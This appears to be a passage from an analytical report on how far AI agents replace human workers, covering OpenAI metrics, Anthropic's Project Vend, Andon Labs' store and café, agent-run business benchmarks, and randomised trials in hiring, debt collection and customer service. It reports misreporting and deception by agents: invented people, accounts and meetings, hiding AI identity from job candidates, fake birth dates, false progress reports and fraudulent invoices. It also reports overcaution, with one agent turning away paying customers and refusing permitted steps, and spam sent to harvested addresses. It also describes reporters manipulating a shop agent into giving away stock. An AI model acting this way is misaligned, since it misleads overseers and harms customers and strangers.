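Running time is a poor measure of output. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total running time as one that spends six hours fixing an important bug. If OpenAI replaced its model with one that did the same work twice as fast, the total would halve with no loss of research. Starting more agents would raise the total even if nobody had time to read what they produced.

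Spending on agents varies widely among researchers, a term that here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 230 working days, $7,000 a day comes to about $1.6 million. OpenAI does not pay its own retail prices, but an outside company would, and it might find that using agents this heavily costs more than employing another researcher.

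OpenAI's other measures have similar limits. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the phases in Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This fits its statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. But planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all of it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

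The best evidence of substitution in the September analysis concerns technical support. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-staffed channel that had taken over the questions. Researchers had apparently begun taking problems to agents instead of colleagues. Those colleagues kept their jobs, and the team that ended its sessions moved on to improving other systems.

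OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced success in the month it was due, so Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI also sells the agents, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in a later post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products, as an example of what greater capability makes possible. However, it published the intervention rates alongside the favourable numbers and warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual measures indicated.

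### A whole research project

Epoch AI has tested agents on something closer to a researcher's full job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) gives early results from InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a new machine learning technique on its own. The standard is the improvement achieved by a recent human paper that the model has never seen, in this case the one that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

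The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite running experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. An agent in this test has to choose the idea as well as carry it out, whereas under OpenAI's definition of an intern, a person chooses the task. The two results are therefore compatible, because a system could be useful on well-defined tasks lasting several days and still be unable to run a successful project.

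Owen and Bye's standard is also much higher than an intern's. Researchers try many ideas that never lead to a paper, so most human attempts might fall well short of a published technique too. Comparing the agents with interns would require giving interns the same problem and computing budget.

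## Agents put in charge of real jobs and businesses

Colleagues or software judged the agents' work at Epoch AI and OpenAI. In a live placement, customers do much of the judging by deciding whether to buy, and the agent's bad decisions cost real money. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### Project Vend, phase one

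For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also search the web, send emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

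Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as restocking the shop, for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real messages. The supply side was therefore partly simulated, although the customers were real.

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, adopted a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and refused requests for harmful substances. But it lost money, mostly through its pricing. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which it would sell for less than it had paid.

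Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

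Customers talked Claudius into many discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. This amounted to a price cut for nearly everyone, so any item that had cost the shop more than three quarters of its list price now sold at a loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

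On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April 1 and recorded a meeting with security that never took place. It explained the episode as an April Fool's joke and went back to work.

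Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The setup misled the agent in some ways, for example by telling it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but that doesn't explain why the agent said it would wear a blazer.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop. It also argued that better prompts and tools could fix many of the failures and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", but these were predictions about a set-up nobody had yet tried.

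### Phase two, with an AI chief executive

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. The agent got a database of customers and orders, a display of what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a person before buying anything. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to offices in New York and London.

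Two more agents joined. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, whose job was to set targets for Claudius and stop it from giving money away.

Results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash became chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. However, it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, with more than 100 refusals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash. These figures are counts and the business was growing, so some of the extra refunds may only reflect extra sales. If so, discounts fell even further relative to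 sales.

Seymour Cash, the manager, ran on the same underlying model as its employee, Claudius, and so shared many of its weaknesses. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Even their ordinary messages could contain errors, such as one that reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. In the Remote Labor Index, a second agent did help as a critic, perhaps because it could compare the work with a client's brief, whereas Seymour Cash often had only Claudius's account of what a customer deserved.

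Claudius also remained naive. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted and announced that a man named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reinstate Seymour Cash.

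### Why no single change can take the credit

Phase two cannot show which change made the shop profitable. If the operators install a new model, a customer database and a rule about checking prices at around the same time, the rise in profit combines the effects of all three and any interactions between them. Testing every combination of six changes (the model, the database, the cost display, the browser, the checking rule and the chief executive) would require 64 trials, which would take one shop more than five years at a month each.

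The comparison is weaker still because the phases overlapped. Anthropic adjusted the set-up throughout, so there is no clean "before" period. Customers' behaviour changed too, as staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Even without new tools, Claudius might have given fewer discounts in the autumn than in the spring because fewer people were asking.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. The evidence for this is better than for the other changes because the checks' intermediate effects are visible. Once Claudius had to research a product before quoting, its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, which is how such a rule should prevent sales below cost. But the new model might have quoted more carefully without the rule, and the cost display would also have made sales below cost less likely. Running the shop for some weeks with the new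 model and the old instructions would have helped to separate these effects.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

After its own staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic gave the phase-one and phase-two set-ups to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent again had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the agent went bankrupt after giving away its entire inventory.

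The losses are a poor forecast of how an agent would do in an ordinary office, because most shops don't serve a room full of people assigned to cheat them. They do bear on Anthropic's results. The newsroom trial put the same system in front of people who had not yet grown bored with it, which makes it a rough test of whether the customers' changed behaviour had helped Anthropic's shop. The newsroom's success in cheating the system suggests that it had. A shop open to the public would need to withstand only a few such customers to stay in business, but they could come back every day.

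### A store in San Francisco

Lukas Petersson's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* says the company moved on to a harder setting because vending machines had become "too easy". That overstates how well the agents did, given what happened in the newsroom. By August 2025 the company had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

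Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company behind the store gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products and prices, designed the branding, commissioned a mural, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone. The store stocked the word game Bananagrams, several books about AI, and candles, which Luna over-ordered, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also made mistakes with employees' schedules.

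daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. An office vending machine trial could not have revealed this behavior because it involves no hiring. A test could now check for this kind of concealment, but its designers would first have to think of it.

The two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). This protects them because their wages might otherwise depend on an agent's bookkeeping. It also means that Luna doesn't have all of an employer's responsibilities.

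By August, Luna had dismissed a worker, according to *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Firing is part of a manager's job, and an agent can't undo its consequences with a refund. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, must at least have let the decision stand. The decision is much harder to evaluate than the sale of a cube below cost, because the evaluation depends on what a competent human manager would have done with the same employee.

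The store's finances were poor. Its founders told Good Morning America that the rent was about $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. According to a summary on Slashdot, a visitor from the news site SFGATE went to the store five months after it opened and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast.

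### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café, which opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, added fresh food, permits and daily deadlines. Its manager, an agent named Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and instructed the baristas through Slack. Mona read the lease and turned it into a prioritised list of tasks, including registering a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, and got a permit for outdoor seating.

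Mona did worse at the daily routine. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

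Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering mistakes on the limited amount of text the model can process at once, which means Mona loses track of earlier orders. That would explain the repeated napkin orders, but not the eggs ordered for a café without a stove. In that case, the agent either had no information about the missing stove or failed to use it.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing an Associated Press story, reports that by early May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore attributes the spending to needless supplies, but gloves, napkins and tinned tomatoes can't have cost anything like $16,000. Andon Labs more convincingly pointed to set-up costs. If the budget also covered the deposit, the landlord was holding most of the missing money.

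The figures for the first two months are harder to excuse. Before wages and rent, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and took in about $9,000, though some of the stock would have lasted beyond June. If both sets of sales figures count from the opening, the café took in about $5,700 in roughly its first month and only $3,300 in its second, as one would expect if many early customers came out of curiosity.

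Andon Labs then changed the model behind Mona. This is the closest any of the company's shops has come to a controlled comparison, because the premises, neighbourhood and kind of business stayed the same. The café was still unprofitable in November, when it had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Despite those results, the new model may have been better than the old one, because the two worked under different conditions. The new model took over after the novelty had begun to fade and the press attention had passed, so it may have faced a harder job. It also inherited its predecessor's stock, supplier accounts, menu and reputation. On the other hand, the baristas had more experience by then and the opening costs were already paid, which would have made the new model look better. The season had also changed,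 and outdoor seating is worth much less in Stockholm in November than in May.

A fairer test would switch between the models every few weeks in random order, with a stocktake at each change. Even that would be slow because the café has so few customers. At eight purchases a day, four weeks under each model would give about 224 purchases per model, and chance alone could produce a difference of nearly a fifth. Waste would be a quicker measure than sales, because every late bread order or unusable delivery can be counted even if no customers come in.

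### Businesses that agents start themselves

Running several businesses side by side removes some of these problems. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had to think of an idea, build a website and find customers, with a bank account, a payment system and the ability to delegate to other agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required delivery within 24 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the sales, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's loss:

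| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. A program that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and ranked above all three models.

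Claude's biggest loss came from its highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes at short notice. The business took in $338 from two sales and lost $503, half of Claude's total loss, so it must have spent about $840. With only five businesses per model and losses this uneven, the gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance.

Andon Labs did have a human benchmark. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. But Claude's websites were at most three days old, and the 4% figure presumably includes established companies with reviews and returning customers. A fair comparison would give human founders the same $1,000 and 77 hours, and many would probably lose money too.

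The models also differed in how much they would do without human help. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, which the rules did not allow. Gemini finished tasks that the other models tried to pass to a human, but twice did so by entering made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Counting requests for help would make Gemini look like the best substitute for a person, but an employer might well prefer an agent that stops and asks.

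Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents looser instructions. Each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on a technology forum and sent so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

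The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents as its executives and staff, and described it in the podcast *Shell Game*. The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done, and a passing joke about a company outing set off a long exchange of planning messages. Ratliff was the founder, the overseer and the narrator, so his account is better evidence of how such failures feel to a manager than of how often they happen.

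The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several companies their own computers and a shared chat, then sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The public can watch the agents, so outsiders can check reports of failures against the record, which they can't do for a shop in a private office. The goals change from time to time, so no agent holds one job for long.

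### Whether profit measures the agent

Profit is an attractive measure of a business manager because it requires no rubric and reflects mistakes that no evaluator listed, but it also depends on the business idea, the location, the costs and luck. At Andon Market, people signed the lease before Luna sold anything. If the store keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would need to sell $15,000 worth a month to cover its rent, and more to pay its two workers, so an excellent human manager might have failed there.

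The same objection is weaker for *Make Me a Million-Bench*, because the agents picked their own businesses, and a founder is responsible for choosing a bad idea. But the evaluators still chose the 24-hour rule, the budget and the week, which fell just before the holidays.

Profit also depends on which costs the evaluator includes. Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent only $360 on everything else. Andon Labs left computing out of the losses it reported for its 15 businesses, so the true losses were larger. Tuutti reports that Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue on many days, but this may reflect low sales rather than an expensive agent. On a day with ten purchases at $10 each, a token bill that matched revenue would be $100, which is less than a café manager would earn in a day.

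A profitable agent could also be dangerous. If some of the people Qwen invoiced had paid, it would have topped Bottleneck Labs' ranking through fraud. The vending machine simulations had the same weakness, since some agents deceived suppliers while building up a high balance.

Some decisions reveal more about the agent than the final balance does because they would be mistakes in any shop, such as quoting a price without knowing the cost or sending customers to an invented payment account. Counting these errors and adding up their cost would separate the losses caused by Luna's ordering from those caused by its rent. The count would still leave out opportunities that a better manager would have seen. To identify those, the evaluator needs to compare the agent with a person doing the same job.

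### The single case as a design

Most of these trials are case reports, like a doctor's account of one unusual patient. They are good at revealing failures that nobody had thought to test for. A benchmark designer would be unlikely to write an item about onion futures, or to ask whether an agent will hide from a job candidate that it is an AI. Once a live placement has exposed a failure, researchers can build it into a simulation and measure how often it happens across many models.

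A single case can also prove that something is possible. Mona got a café open, which shows that an agent can deal with landlords, wholesalers and permits, but one case cannot show how often other agents would succeed.

Case reports are weakest as evidence of how often something happens. Claudius had one identity crisis in about a month. If such episodes occur at random, that count is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one every three years to more than five a month, and an employer would treat agents at those two extremes very differently.

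None of the shops was compared with a similar one run by a human. Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than it would expect of a human manager. That is easy to believe about the payment account Claudius invented, but less obvious for the discounts, since a new shop assistant might also have given too much away to several hundred persistent and likeable colleagues. New shops and cafés often lose money under human owners too.

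Unusual customers skewed the results in both directions. Some tried to break the agent, which made it look worse than it would in ordinary trade. Others bought things because an AI was selling them. Luna acknowledged in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after the store opened, that novelty brings people in only once. A trial that ends while people are still coming out of curiosity will therefore overstate the agent's sales. Early coverage of the café overstated them in the same way. PYMNTS ran a headline about booming business roughly six months before Tuutti found fewer than ten purchases on most days.

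Live placements also burden people who never agreed to take part. Willison objects to wasting the time of suppliers and the police on an agent's mistakes. The strangers who received Qwen's invoices had more reason to complain. Simulations avoid this problem, but in live trials it limits how many careless agents researchers can decently release.

Andon Labs has a stake in how these trials turn out. Y Combinator, which invested in the company, describes its aim in *Andon Labs* as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", and the company runs a platform for such businesses. Successful trials would help sell the platform, while failures support its AI safety testing and make better stories. This may be why the company has been so open about failures such as those involving eggs and candles.

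Human intervention is the hardest of these problems to correct for. People restocked the shelves, approved Claudius's purchases, stopped the onion contract and removed an impostor from the chief executive's post. Luna refers some decisions to what it calls "the Board". Fortune reports that Petersson described these businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". That can't be entirely accurate for any shop where a person has to approve purchases. Andon Labs and Anthropic do disclose the help, unlike some companies whose AI products have depended on hidden workers.

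Each time someone rescues the agent, its record looks better than its unaided work. The onion contract was small, at 400 pounds of onions for $260, but the agents had already remarked that the arrangement "could work for other bulk sourcing". Not every intervention is a rescue, since a human shopkeeper doesn't need to know the law on onions if a colleague does, and stacking shelves was never part of the agent's job. A log of every intervention, noting who stepped in, how long it took and what the agent would otherwise have done, would let readers estimate how much of a manager's job the people around the agent were still doing.

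## Controlled comparisons of AI and human workers in the same job

An employer with thousands of similar cases can get the human comparison that Project Vend lacked by randomly assigning each case to the AI or a member of staff. Companies rarely assign work this way, so the AI and the staff may get different mixes of cases. Suppose an AI and a team of people are equally good, each resolving 90% of simple complaints and 50% of complicated ones. If 80% of the AI's cases are simple but only 20% of the team's are, the AI will resolve 82% of its cases and the team 58%. Companies that replace customer service staff without a control group can easily mistake a difference like this for better performance. With random assignment and enough cases, both sides get about the same mix, so any difference in results comes from the worker or from something that goes with the worker, such as longer hours.

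### Job interviews

In 2025, Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam tested an AI interviewer at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports 70,884 applications from March to June, 67,056 of them eligible. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to the AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

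The AI, a voice agent called Anna, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to commute. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

Most of the firm's recruiters (61%) had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. The results went the other way:

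| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The 95% interval for the difference in offers runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

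These figures include everyone the firm assigned to the AI, even when the interview failed. In about 5% of AI interviews the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and in 7% the system broke down. Excluding those applicants would have made the AI look better and undone the random assignment, because only applicants whose AI interviews went smoothly would have remained.

About 82% of the people who started the job in each group were still there a month later. The AI increased the number of people who started, but not the share who stayed. That is still a good result for the firm, because recruiters could have made more offers by accepting weaker applicants. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

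One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI interviews were more thorough. The median AI interview covered nine topics and the median human interview covered five, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a requirement. But the groups also differed in who had conducted the interviews that recruiters judged, since recruiters did so themselves only in the human group. People may be more generous, or less sure of their doubts, when they read about an applicant they never spoke to. A third group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated this effect from the AI's skill as an interviewer.

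The AI replaced recruiters only in the interview stage, since people still made the hiring decisions. Those decisions took longer after AI interviews. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. AI interviews happened sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days with an AI interviewer and 19 with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing.

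Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, probably partly because it could interview them immediately. Those who chose it had slightly lower test scores on average, so a firm that let applicants choose and then compared the two groups would have underrated the AI. Applicants who answered a survey were about equally willing to recommend the firm after either kind of interview, although they found the AI less natural.

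Applicants elsewhere may be less keen on AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), another recruitment experiment, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and applicants could not choose a human interviewer instead, so the length may have deterred them more than the AI did.

The savings depend on local wages. If setting up the AI costs *F*, a human interview costs *h* and an AI interview costs *a*, the firm breaks even after *F*/(*h* − *a*) interviews. Jabarian and Henkel put *F* at $10,000 and *h* at $2.48 in a low-wage country. If *a* is $1.30, the firm breaks even after about 8,500 interviews. If *a* is $3.03, the firm never breaks even, because each AI interview costs more than a human one. These are rough estimates, and they leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

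Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, which limited their freedom to pick favourable outcomes.

### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a Chinese consumer lender in which AI performed poorly at phoning borrowers who had missed a payment. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these debts from the start. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then human callers took over.

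The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, discounting later payments at 24% a year, roughly the lender's interest rate. The AI group was 9 percentage points behind after the first day of calls and 12 points behind by day 5. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but then hardly changed. A year later, the lender had still collected about 1% less from the borrowers the AI had called first.

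Those borrowers were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. To test whether any poor start would have this effect, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, when collection is less effective. These borrowers paid 1.5 points less on the first day but caught up within a few days. This suggests that the AI itself did some lasting damage. However, no group of human callers was as ineffective as the AI, so a human caller who was that ineffective might do the same damage.

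The experiment gave the AI only four days, so the researchers used one of the lender's existing rules to study a longer period. Nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) stayed with the AI permanently, while larger ones went to people by day 6. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so comparing debts just below and just above the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, comes close to random assignment. The AI's shortfall reached 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year. Strictly, this result applies only to debts of about 300 yuan.

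Part of the gap came from differences in calling practices. Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often than the AI on the first day. In the first days, they also put pressure on borrowers by calling their relatives and colleagues much more often than the AI did. In April 2022 the lender stopped both the human callers and the AI from making such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it.

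The AI still did worse in conversation. It was 21 percentage points less likely than a human caller to get a promise to pay on the first call a borrower answered, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Even after subtracting callers' wages, the lender did better with human callers, except on small debts, where the two were about equal.

### Why the two experiments disagree

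Choi and colleagues suggest that people may keep an advantage in persuading others to do something costly. This is plausible because a job applicant gains by answering the interviewer's questions, whereas a borrower who is short of money gains, at least for the moment, by hanging up.

But the technology also differed. The debt collector's AI, from 2021 and 2022, sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, replied from a script and had an obviously synthetic voice. In 2025, Anna used a large language model to compose its questions. Even within the debt study, one set of upgrades in the autumn of 2021 raised the AI's collections through day 5 by 3 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current AI callers, though it is good evidence about scripted ones. Giving a modern voice agent the same random half of the lender's debts would show how much of the gap was due to the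 task.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can also change the result. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 sales experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human sellers did, but disclosing at the start of the call that they were AI cut their success rate by 80%. The AI interviewer Anna also disclosed that it was an AI, yet its applicants still got more offers than those interviewed by humans, perhaps because people see an interview as a step towards something they want and a sales call as an interruption.

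### Customer service at Alibaba

A third experiment tested an agent that could carry out a service request from start to finish. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. The company randomised workers rather than customers. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI that answered some of their customers, while another 345 answered all of their customers themselves.

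The AI handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. An algorithm monitored its chats and passed those with signs of trouble to the supervising worker, who could also step in at any time. The AI finished 35% of its chats without a person taking over. That is about 2% of all chats, a better measure of substitution in this job than the 35%.

On the standardised problems, chats were 16.8% shorter in the AI group. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. If Alibaba had looked only at speed and repeat contacts, the AI would have seemed a clear success, but on ratings alone it would have seemed a failure. Only 17% of chats in the study received a rating, but the response rate was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the lower ratings.

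Wang and colleagues also compared the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of AI chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Algorithm found a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Algorithm found an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

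Only the chats in the first row saved time. In the other rows, customers waited longer than if they had started with a person. These comparisons rely on matching chats by customer, worker and type of issue, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised results. For example, a customer who later became upset with the AI may have been angrier from the start than the matched customer.

### Narrow duties and short trials

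All three experiments tested only a small part of a job. Interviewing is one of eight steps in the recruitment firm's process, and Alibaba gave Taobao's AI only problems it thought the AI could solve. This limit is hard to avoid because work such as running a department or keeping a client for ten years can't be divided into thousands of similar cases.

Each result also comes from one employer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that the interview study covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. These jobs pay roughly $280 to $435 a month, and many workers in the industry leave within a year. Hospital manager jobs attract fewer applicants, and a bad hire costs much more.

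Short trials can miss slow effects. The lasting loss in the debt experiment was small, and the researchers could detect it only because they followed the borrowers for a year. Alibaba's 17-day trial was too short to show whether customers who disliked the AI later shopped elsewhere. Retention after one month is likewise a weak measure of how good a recruiter's hires turn out to be.

Most experiments on office work have studied AI that assists employees rather than AI that replaces them. In *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026), a trial registered with an American economics association, Iavor Bojinov of Harvard Business School plans to randomly assign about 2,000 employees of a large company to use agents built by staff, a centrally built agent or a standard assistant. Employees in every group remain in charge of the work, so even a large effect would be evidence of augmentation.

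### Effects on the remaining staff

A trial that measures only the AI's cases leaves out any effect on the cases humans handle. At Alibaba, only human workers served customers with non-standard problems, yet these customers rated the workers 0.09 points higher in the AI group. With the AI handling some chats, the workers switched away from their remaining ones less often. The average rating over all chats did not change noticeably, because the small gain applied to many more customers than the large loss.

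Workers put less effort into chats they took over from the AI when the algorithm passed them a customer who was already upset. They wrote fewer messages, replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of rescuing these conversations. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own initiative, did better. An employer could give the job of stepping in to specialist supervisors who watch more closely, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and might forget how to handle ordinary ones.

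In the debt study, improving the AI made the human callers look worse. After upgrades in autumn 2021, the AI collected more in the first five days, and the callers collected 3 points less on day 6 because the borrowers most willing to pay had already paid. The total stayed about the same. Callers earn performance pay on what they collect, so improving the AI could lower their wages even if their own work didn't change.

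Such effects also make it risky to predict the results of a complete changeover from a partial trial. At the recruitment firm, the same recruiters conducted their own interviews and reviewed the AI's. If the AI did all the interviewing, they would have more time to review, and the delay might disappear. They might also get worse at judging interviews once they no longer conducted any.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

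In medicine, a bad decision can hurt a patient long before there are enough cases for a comparison. Utah deals with this by loosening supervision in stages. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

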